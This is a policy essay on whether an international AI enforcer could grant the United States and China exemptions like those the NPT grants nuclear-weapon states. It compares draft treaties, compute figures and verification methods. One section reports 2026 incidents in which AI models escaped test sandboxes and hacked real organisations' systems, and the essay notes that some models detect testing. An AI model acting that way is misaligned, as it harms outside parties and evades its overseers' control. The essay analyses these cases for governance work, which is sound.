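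The 2026 conference's failure to agree on a final document is weaker evidence that the treaty or its inspections are collapsing. No country's safeguards agreement depends on a conference document, and governments from every side still declared their support for the NPT. An attack on inspected plants also doesn't have to prevent agreement at a conference. Israel bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq in 1981, yet members agreed on a final document in 1985, when American and Soviet arsenals were close to their Cold War peak. Chatham House says the two superpowers made that agreement possible by setting their differences aside. The leading powers did not do so in 2026.

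### Do exempt states have less reason to limit inspection?

A government that escapes inspection does not bear the burden of it, so it may have less reason to object when inspectors want more access in other countries. If so, unequal safeguards could have made inspection more intrusive for the countries that accept it.

The 1971 rules fit this idea. West Germany, Japan and other countries expecting full inspection worked to limit it. The model comprehensive agreement caps routine inspection and normally confines inspectors to selected points within a plant. The United States had less to fear from stricter rules because it could leave any plant it considered sensitive off its list of those open to inspection.

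Exemption explains states' later behaviour less well. Russia, which is largely exempt, led the resistance to the state-level concept and voted against reporting Iran. Germany, which is fully inspected, sponsored the resolution to report Iran with three nuclear-weapon states. Japan and Australia supported the additional protocol early, even though it applied to them in full. Alliances and rivalries seem to explain these positions better.

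The best evidence comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same rules for every member. In 1984, during the negotiations, the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to go almost anywhere at short notice. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987, and American officials had to seriously consider that foreign inspectors might enter secret US military sites. In 1991 the United States backed away from its proposal.

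The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice "challenge" inspections, but the host country can shroud equipment and restrict where inspectors go. In the convention's first 25 years, no member asked for one.

The United States was able to support strong inspection powers in the standard text of the additional protocol while keeping a right to refuse them at home. If the nuclear-weapon states had had to accept the whole text themselves, they might have insisted on a weaker one.

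## How proposals for international AI oversight treat the leading powers

An AI enforcer is a proposed international body with the power to verify and enforce a limited set of rules on dangerous AI development. It might check that nobody trains an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power, or that large stocks of AI chips are where their owners say they are. Copyright, privacy, jobs and most other questions about AI would stay with national governments.

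Anyone designing a body to enforce AI rules has to decide how to treat the United States and China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Some proposals apply the same rules to these two countries as to everyone else. Others would have them inspect each other, or give them special rights or exemptions.

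### Why the IAEA is the usual model

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an AI agency similar to the IAEA in 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), one of the first draft treaties on the subject. The comparison appeals to people because AI, like nuclear technology, has both civilian and military uses, and because its most advanced forms depend on equipment that few companies can make.

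Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading AI model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for these chips. TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors could count chips much as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies, and counting chips would be far easier than searching for software.

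The NPT is also a possible model for getting countries to join an AI treaty. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2024 that the NPT makes access to peaceful nuclear technology conditional. An AI treaty could similarly offer chips or AI services to countries that let inspectors in.

But an agency enforcing AI rules would need more power than the IAEA, which can only report a breach and leave the penalty to the UN Security Council. Gomes therefore calls for one that is "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA.

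### One limit for every country

The 2023 draft treaty would impose a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and set a common limit on the computing power that any member could use to train a model. The draft borrows from both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it is closer to the convention in applying the same limit to every member.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop the training of any model above a set threshold. Some controls would be in the chips, which might stop working if a regulator revoked their licence. Governments would also limit chip production, keep a register of who made and bought the chips, and require cloud companies to check their largest customers. An international body, perhaps modelled on the IAEA, would coordinate declarations and inspections.

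The ceiling would be global, but some countries would have more say than others in how it worked. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the G7, the OECD or the UN could convene a council to decide which chips need export approval and how to classify buyers. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. If either group ran the council, the United States and its allies could decide which buyers to trust without giving China a vote.

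Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the NPT and the IAEA have struggled to enforce the rules against "powerful actors", and give North Korea as their example. They add that most other nuclear-weapon states have complied or come under pressure to do so. But the five nuclear-weapon states have hardly any inspection duties to comply with, and the paper misses this main difficulty. Its discussion of the NPT mentions the five states but not their exemptions, so it is unclear how the proposed body would avoid copying those exemptions.

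### Leading powers that inspect each other

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues look for lessons in five sets of security arrangements for nuclear safeguards, American and Russian nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports of sensitive goods. One option they raise is an agreement between the United States and China that borrows from the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons.

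Under the first of these treaties, signed in 1991, each country accepted the same limits and sent its own inspectors to the other for both routine and short-notice visits. At certain sites, inspectors kept watch around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Each side also monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus.

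An AI agreement might put American inspectors in Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors in American ones. The two countries with the most advanced AI would then be the most closely inspected, whereas under the NPT the countries with the most nuclear weapons are among the least closely inspected. Unless the agreement gave other governments a role, they would have to rely on what Washington and Beijing told them.

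A two-country agreement can also collapse over an unrelated dispute, because inspections end if either country leaves. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

### Starting with a weak system

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is fairly optimistic that countries could verify limits on AI training if they prepared well. The strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, and the states involved accepted considerable intrusion. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker argues that data centres would be no harder to open to inspection than nuclear sites were if engineers could develop ways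 to check chips without exposing the data on them.

All of those strong systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's coverage grew in stages, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting AI oversight with a limited system that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly when governments become willing.

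The missile treaties support this advice better than the IAEA does. The agency's coverage expanded in countries without nuclear weapons, while the gaps in the nuclear-weapon states remained. If an AI agreement began with weak inspection of the leading powers, those powers would also have to agree to strengthen it.

### Reserved seats for leading countries

Wasil and colleagues also raise the possibility of a broader agreement with "permanent seats or extra decision-making power" for countries that lead in AI. They point to the IAEA's board, where 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention also reserves some of its council's 41 seats for members with the most advanced chemical industries in their regions.

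A country can hold a reserved seat without being exempt from inspection. Japan regularly sits on the IAEA's board because of its nuclear industry and still accepts full inspection. Permanent seats on an AI body would matter much more if each holder could block inspections.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published the most detailed draft in November 2025. MIRI thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. The draft bans artificial superintelligence, defined as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

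Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the draft limits the number of calculations used in training. It bans training that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations, with exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs permission. The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a declared and monitored site.

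In realistic conditions, sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful calculations a second. At that rate, they would reach a total of 10²² in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily but would struggle to break the main ban.

The training limits are the same for every member, but the United States and China have far more power over how the agreement works. They are initially the only members of its Executive Council. The table shows the practical effects.

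| Matter | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for training above 10²² calculations | Inspectors from both must approve, wherever it takes place | No vote |
| Short-notice "challenge" inspections | Either can block one | Can request one |
| Information gathered by the treaty's technical body | Receive all of it | No such guarantee |
| Amendments | Take effect once both agree | Can suggest them |
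| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and must give up or disable large chip clusters | The same |

A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, but France would have no vote on a similar project in California. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China, although the draft allows the council to add other countries.

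Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of where power lies. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country might catch up within a couple of years. An agreement therefore needs both countries. Scher and colleagues also think that having few decision-makers would let it adapt quickly.

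The veto on challenge inspections is a serious weakness in the MIRI draft, which allows an inspection only if the whole council agrees. If China suspected a secret project in Nevada, the United States could veto the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within 12 hours. The council in the MIRI draft also seems to need consensus to find that a member has broken the agreement, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

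The draft partly makes up for this by having the United States and China each run their own checks with satellites and other intelligence. Members must not interfere with this monitoring. The draft also protects whistleblowers, who might reveal a project that neither satellites nor inspectors could find. Challenge inspections are only for suspected sites, while declared data centres are monitored continuously.

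### Military and government projects in the draft

The MIRI draft has no exemption for armies or intelligence agencies. Its training limits apply to work "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", which includes a government's own projects. Large military clusters must be declared like any others.

However, Article VII provides for "differentiated verification approaches" for those clusters, depending partly on how sensitive a site is to national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors".

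In their notes, Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies might not want their data centres monitored, so this clause should make the agreement easier to accept. They say someone would still have to verify that these sites were not doing banned work. They also warn that unequal methods could damage the agreement if members thought them unfair.

Every member can use this clause, so it does not formally favour the leading powers, though in practice it would help the countries with the most military data centres. It is much narrower than a nuclear-weapon state's right to keep plants off its safeguards list, because the sites stay under the training limits and some form of monitoring.

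The draft would also preserve part of the leaders' advantage. Countries could keep running models they had trained before the agreement, a little like the NPT's 1967 cut-off, and nobody would have to share a model with other members. Having to stop training new frontier models would hurt the leaders most, but they would keep the best existing ones.

Any member of the agreement could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes as a last resort, against a country that was trying to build superintelligence. On paper, these could target the United States or China as well as a country outside the agreement. But few governments would dare to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, so the threat would mostly affect weaker states.

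### Proposals that cover only civilian AI

A proposal can also exempt governments by leaving out military AI. Robert Trager and colleagues did this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which proposed an international organisation to certify whether countries regulated civilian AI to an agreed standard. Members could then ban imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries.

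A country could keep its certificate under this scheme while its armed forces trained whatever models they liked. Every country could use the exemption, but it would most benefit those able to build advanced military AI. Existing AI law has similar gaps.

### Exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts AI systems used or sold "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a government or a private company. If a system also has a civilian use, the Act covers that use.

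The Act excludes AI made and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

In 2026 the second exclusion became the subject of a dispute over how far regulators' powers extend inside AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they tested and contained their models. Some lawyers argued that the research exclusion exempted such testing from the Act. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

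The lawyers' argument is strongest for an unreleased model and much harder to make for one already on sale, because the exclusion covers only work done before release. Even for an unreleased model, the Commission could argue that the tests took place in real-world conditions, since the companies' agents had reached real computers belonging to outsiders. The companies could reply that they had meant the tests to stay inside a simulation.

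The dispute matters for an AI inspectorate because a project may be most dangerous before any product exists. If the inspectorate had the same research exclusion, it might have to wait until a company released its model before inspecting it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI. The United States signed on the first day, while China took no part in the negotiations.

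Under Article 3, a country "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests. It must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all, nor most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

Even without these exemptions, the convention would contain little for an enforcer to act on. Its rules on risk apply to AI systems in general, and the 2026 survey found that they create no obligations specific to general-purpose models. A country could therefore join without accepting any limit on how powerful a model its companies train.

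Governments have made less progress on military AI. About a third of the countries at a February 2026 summit agreed to a declaration on the use of AI in war, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China had agreed in writing to talk about AI risks and to warn each other about incidents. They had not agreed to limit AI development or to let anyone inspect it.

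The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with more than 20 other governments. The non-binding declaration acknowledged that AI could pose serious risks and that many of them should be addressed through international cooperation. At a meeting a year later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

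In May 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to begin a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. At a summit that September, the two governments set up the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

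The September statements match closely but name the technology differently. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), yet the Chinese statement still refers to AI. This could cause confusion in a treaty, since researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and banning that would be very different from banning AI.

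The best-known agreement on military AI rests on a remark by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

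Even under a written version, a human could be "involved" by choosing each target or by approving a whole operation in advance, and an outside inspector would find it hard to tell which had happened.

MIRI suggests that the two countries work towards its treaty in stages. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The incident channel agreed in September is a small part of the second stage.

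## Which exemptions an AI enforcer could accept

The United States and China have never negotiated limits on AI development, so nobody knows which exemptions they would demand. Their nuclear agreements give some clues. The American additional protocol lets Washington refuse inspectors on national security grounds, and China's gives inspectors no extra access. Both governments would probably want to keep foreigners out of military projects, protect their companies' secrets and keep the right to leave any agreement.

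An AI enforcer might have to grant an exemption for political reasons, because a leading power would otherwise stay out. But the exemption is workable only if the enforcer can still do its job afterwards. Suppose the United States would join only with a full military exemption, and the most dangerous project in the world was an American military one. The enforcer would then have to choose between American membership and a chance of stopping the project.

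Which exemptions an enforcer can live with therefore depends on what it is trying to prevent. It might face three dangers:

- Dangerous capabilities could spread to more companies, governments or criminals.
- Developers could lose control of their most advanced systems.
- A government could use its AI to dominate other countries.

Governments wrote the NPT mainly to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, so copying its exemptions into AI oversight should do the least damage where the worry is the spread of AI.

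### The four nuclear exemptions applied to AI

The table gives an AI counterpart for each nuclear exemption and shows whether an enforcer that granted it could still guard against each danger.

| Exemption | AI counterpart | Spread | Loss of control | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status fixed by a cut-off date | Countries that have leading models by a certain date may keep developing them | Partly, if leaders keep their models secure | Not in the leading countries | No |
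| Volunteered list of sites | Leading powers choose which data centres to open | Partly | Only at listed sites | No |
| Right to withdraw items | Leading powers may remove chips or models after giving notice | Partly | Only until they withdraw them | No |
| Civilian–military split | Inspectors cover companies but not armed forces | Partly | Only in civilian projects | No |

None of these exemptions leaves much protection against domination, because each gives more freedom to the governments best placed to dominate others. Their effects on the other two dangers depend more on the details.

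A cut-off date does the most harm when it applies to countries. The NPT's date is now 59 years old and still exempts the same five states. An exemption for equipment made before a set date would matter less each year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total computing power grew at that rate, chips exempted today would supply 40 per cent of it after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three.

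Letting a country choose which sites to list for inspection would leave a bigger gap in AI oversight than it does in nuclear safeguards. The United States already has thousands of bombs, so one more uninspected plant hardly matters, but one unlisted data centre could be enough to break an AI agreement. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 AI chips. If each chip did as much useful work as an Nvidia H100, about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, Colossus could do 2 × 10²⁰ a second and would pass the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in 83 minutes. It would pass a limit a hundred times higher in less than six days.

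That speed also makes a right of withdrawal dangerous. If a government could remove a data centre from inspection on short notice, it might finish a banned training run before the other members met to discuss it. A notice period of several months would help with chips, but not with models, because the government could copy a model before giving notice.

The civilian–military split might seem the most modest of the four, because an exemption for government-owned sites would cover little at first. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of AI supercomputing power had risen rapidly, while the share held by governments and universities had fallen. But a government could rent a company's chips or take them over. India needed imported uranium to free its own for weapons, whereas a data centre could use the same chips for paying customers and a secret military project on the same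 day.

Even a small military exemption could be too large. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. Epoch AI also estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power acquired since 2022 went to the United States, which suggests an American total of about 14.4 million H100s. If the armed forces held 1 per cent of that, they would have the equivalent of 144,000 H100s, enough to pass the MIRI limit in about two hours.

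### Would exempting the leaders exempt the danger?

The case for tolerating the nuclear exemptions rests on three premises:

1. The main danger is that more countries will get nuclear weapons.
2. Uninspected plants in the five nuclear-weapon states do little to give other countries those weapons.
3. The five already have nuclear weapons, and inspecting their civilian plants would not disarm them.

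If all three premises are true, safeguards can achieve most of their purpose without covering the five nuclear-weapon states. Many non-aligned governments would dispute the first, since they regard existing arsenals as a danger too. The other two are mostly true. France secretly helped Israel build Dimona, but that was before the NPT existed.

For AI, a similar argument leads to the opposite conclusion:

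1. A main danger is that developers will lose control of an AI system.
2. This will happen first in the most advanced projects.
3. Those projects are in the countries that would get exemptions.
4. The harm would reach other countries.

If these premises are true, an enforcer that exempted the leaders would be leaving out the likeliest source of the danger.

People disagree most about the first premise. MIRI thinks loss of control would probably kill everyone, while many others think developers can keep their systems under control. If the spread of AI is the only serious danger, the premise is false and the nuclear model looks much better.

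The third premise is easier to support. Dror Poleg, a commentator, used Epoch AI's database to chart the computing power used to train leading models, and the United States and China account for nearly all of that power. The database covers only a selection of notable models, so it could omit a secret project elsewhere, but such a project would need a very large number of chips.

The second and fourth premises were mostly theory until 2026, when several leading models broke into real computer systems during tests.

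### The laboratory incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

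The search had missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August and described it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe. In all four cases, the model had been wrongly told that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

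These incidents were far from a catastrophe. Anthropic's models were pursuing tasks that people had set, and they were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their abilities. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on a failure of its operational security, but also on the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

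The incidents partly support the second premise, since hacking on this scale requires a capable model, but they don't show that only leading laboratories have the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic looked for incidents and published what they found, while a less careful developer with a weaker model might never check. If carelessness matters more than capability, the worst accident could happen at a company well behind the leaders.

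The cases support the fourth premise more strongly, because each one affected outsiders. The models came from American companies, so an exemption for American projects would have covered them. The fourth case also suggests that an enforcer could not rely on developers to report everything, because Anthropic wanted to find such cases and still took about seven months to notice it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

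The pace of research also affects how much an exemption would matter. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

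Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

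METR also reviewed Anthropic's own account of the risks, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

At 1.1 times the earlier pace, little would change for an enforcer. At 2.9 times, an exempt laboratory could pull far ahead of inspected ones within a year or two, and its government would gain an advantage that the agreement had helped to create. Yearly findings like the IAEA's would also come too late, because a laboratory could train and replace several models in a year, while a uranium store changes little in that time.

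### How much computing power would stay covered?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a sense of how much computing power an exemption would remove from oversight. Of the AI computing power acquired since 2022, 72 per cent ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including Chinese-made chips) and about 18 per cent in the rest of the world.

An exemption could also depend on who owns the chips instead of where they are. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent. The table shows what would stay under inspection with each type of exemption.

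| Who is exempt | Covered, by location | Covered, by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% |
| China only | 90% | About 95% |
| United States only | 28% | At most 29% |
| United States and China | 18% | At most 24% |

The owner figures are upper limits because other American companies have chips too.

Exempting the United States would remove far more computing power from inspection than exempting any other country. Exempting only China, the second power in AI, would remove just a tenth of the world's total. The United States would hardly accept an exemption for China alone, and China would not accept one for the United States alone.

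The American share seems to be rising. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), gives it as 78 per cent of new computing power in the first half of 2026. If that share held, an American exemption would leave 22 per cent of new capacity under inspection.

All these percentages make a partial system look better than it is. Epoch AI points out that frontier laboratories do not use most of the world's AI chips. The share of chips a system covers may therefore differ from the share of the most advanced work it covers. If both leading powers were exempt, the system would still cover 18 per cent of computing power but, judging by Poleg's chart, almost none of the training of leading models.

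Smuggling makes the figures for China less certain. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The ownership figures exclude smuggled chips.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, has rented advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. An exemption for Chinese users would cover chips they rent in Malaysia, which an exemption for chips located in China would leave under inspection. The agreement's drafters would have to define the exemption by location, owner or user, and each government would probably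 prefer the definition that exempted the most of its own chips.

### Models are easier to copy than plutonium

A theft of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but an inventory would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model, because the original stays where it was. Inspectors would have to check who had access to the model and whether a copy had left the building, which is much harder than weighing the remaining plutonium.

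A developer may be able to learn from a model without stealing it. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) describes how Chinese developers use the output of American models to train their own, a method called distillation. US officials have warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property rights. The article does not show how much ability passes from one model to the other, but distillation gives rivals a way to develop their own models that has no nuclear equivalent.

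Exempting the leaders in AI could make an agreement less effective at stopping advanced models from spreading, even though limiting spread is where the nuclear exemptions do best. Thieves could target each new model from an exempt laboratory, and rivals might use its outputs to train their own. A cut-off date would limit how many countries were allowed to train advanced models, but it would not limit how many ended up with one unless the exempt laboratories had very good security.

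Chips are easier to count, and they matter for running a model as well as for training it. But they can run a foreign model as readily as a domestic one, so an inspector who counted every chip in an American data centre would still not know whose models it was running. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead also gives Chinese models a way to spread.

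### Deterrence between exempt powers

The five nuclear-weapon states can all retaliate against a nuclear attack, so an extra hundred uninspected warheads would probably not let one of them dominate another. Deterrence has had some alarming moments, but it makes the nuclear exemptions less dangerous.

Two exempt AI powers might not deter each other in the same way. Neither would know how far ahead or behind it was, or whether better AI might let it disable the other's weapons or communications. The power that was behind might be tempted to attack the other's data centres before the gap grew too wide. The United States already has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, whereas American and Russian nuclear arsenals have been roughly equal for decades.

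Nuclear weapons would still protect China and Russia from an American government with far better AI, unless the AI could find and destroy those weapons. Countries without that protection, such as Brazil and Indonesia, would have the most to fear from an AI agreement that exempted the leading powers, and would be least able to object to it.

### Rost's non-domination critique

One standard for judging this kind of inequality is non-domination, which the political philosopher Philip Pettit developed. It requires that nobody have an unchecked power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. A kind master who never gives orders still violates this standard, because he could start giving them at any time.

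Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies this standard and five others to the IAEA, which many people propose as a model for AI. Rost asks whether those affected by decisions can effectively challenge, review and override them, and grades the answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Rost rates the IAEA "strained" on non-domination because the five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons but prohibit other countries from getting them, their politics limit the agency's independence, and the states that cause most concern can refuse the additional protocol.

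Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgements. "Strained" seems about right, since countries without nuclear weapons can outvote the five on the IAEA's board but cannot overcome a veto in the Security Council. The point about the additional protocol is weaker. Brazil would say its right to refuse the protocol protects it from domination. A voluntary rule lets a government under suspicion avoid scrutiny, but it also gives a weaker country some control over inspectors it suspects of serving stronger countries.

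Rost rates the agency "strong" on accountability because inspectors can measure physical things. That rating fits Japan much better than the United States, where inspectors measure only the contents of one storage facility.

For AI, the standard would rule out an exemption that other members could never end, even if they had all agreed to it at the start. Members of the NPT accepted the 1967 cut-off, and most now have no practical way to change it.

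### Is a partial system better than none?

Supporters of a partial system can reply that the United States and China may refuse equal rules, which would leave a choice between unequal rules and no agreement. The NPT was unequal from the start, and 182 states now have comprehensive safeguards. An AI agreement could start small, show that inspection works and add the leading powers later, much as Baker recommends.

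This is a good argument if spread is the main danger. The 18 per cent of computing power outside the United States and China equals about 3.6 million H100s, eighteen times the number of chips in Colossus in March 2025. Without an agreement, a third or fourth country could use that computing power to join the race. Inspectors would also gain experience, as the IAEA did at the British enrichment plant.

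This argument is much weaker if the main danger is loss of control, since the leading projects would carry on as before. An agreement could even make things worse. Politicians might tell voters that AI was under international control when inspectors had never seen the most advanced models. The agreement would also increase the leaders' advantage by holding back everyone else.

Developers in covered countries could avoid the rules by renting chips in exempt ones. A company in France could not easily rent a foreign enrichment plant and bring home bomb material, but it could remotely train a model on chips in Texas. A partial AI agreement would therefore need exempt powers to promise not to rent large amounts of computing power to developers evading inspection. Verifying that promise would still require checks inside the exempt countries.

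The exemptions would probably not shrink by themselves, judging by the IAEA's history. The five nuclear-weapon states had no reason to give up a permanent privilege, and India opened more reactors to inspection only because it badly needed foreign fuel and technology. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, so other countries have much less to offer it in return for accepting inspections.

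A partial agreement would be worth having if it slowed the spread of dangerous AI and did not prevent a fuller one. But governments should not rely on it to prevent loss of control unless it covers the leading projects.

### Exemptions that could work

The enforcer could still do its job with some narrower exemptions. These limit how inspectors work or what they publish, or leave out things too small to matter, but don't put a leading project outside the rules.

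Protecting secrets is the most important of these. METR's work at Anthropic shows how this can be done and how much evidence it can keep from readers. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

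An enforcer would want such information kept secret too, because publishing it could spread dangerous capabilities. But this secrecy means outsiders have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence. Governments would be less willing than the public to do that, and would probably insist on inspectors from several countries, including rivals, who could all see the evidence even if they could not remove it.

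Anthropic also let METR in voluntarily and did not give it unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. An enforcer would need stronger terms:

- Inspectors have a right to enter, and the host can protect secrets but cannot use them as a reason to refuse an inspection.
- If the host hides something, it must offer another way to check the same fact, such as an instrument that shows only a pass or a fail.
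- Inspectors can publish what they were unable to verify and name the country responsible.

The last condition would avoid the vagueness of the IAEA's joint finding for the five nuclear-weapon states.

Secrecy is easier to allow if inspectors check hardware instead of testing models. Rost points out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. Inspectors can count chips and check how much computation the chips have done without seeing what a model has learned, just as they can weigh plutonium without understanding a bomb's design. This would work best for enforcing limits on training, but it would not show whether a model below the limit was safe.

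Military sites could have different inspection methods, as the MIRI draft proposes, if they obeyed the same training limits as civilian sites. Monitoring would have to be continuous, since a cluster can break a limit between monthly visits. Inspectors would also need to know that chips had not been moved elsewhere. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses methods that help regulators locate chips, and cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. A system that lost track of that many chips could not safely let armies move theirs unobserved.

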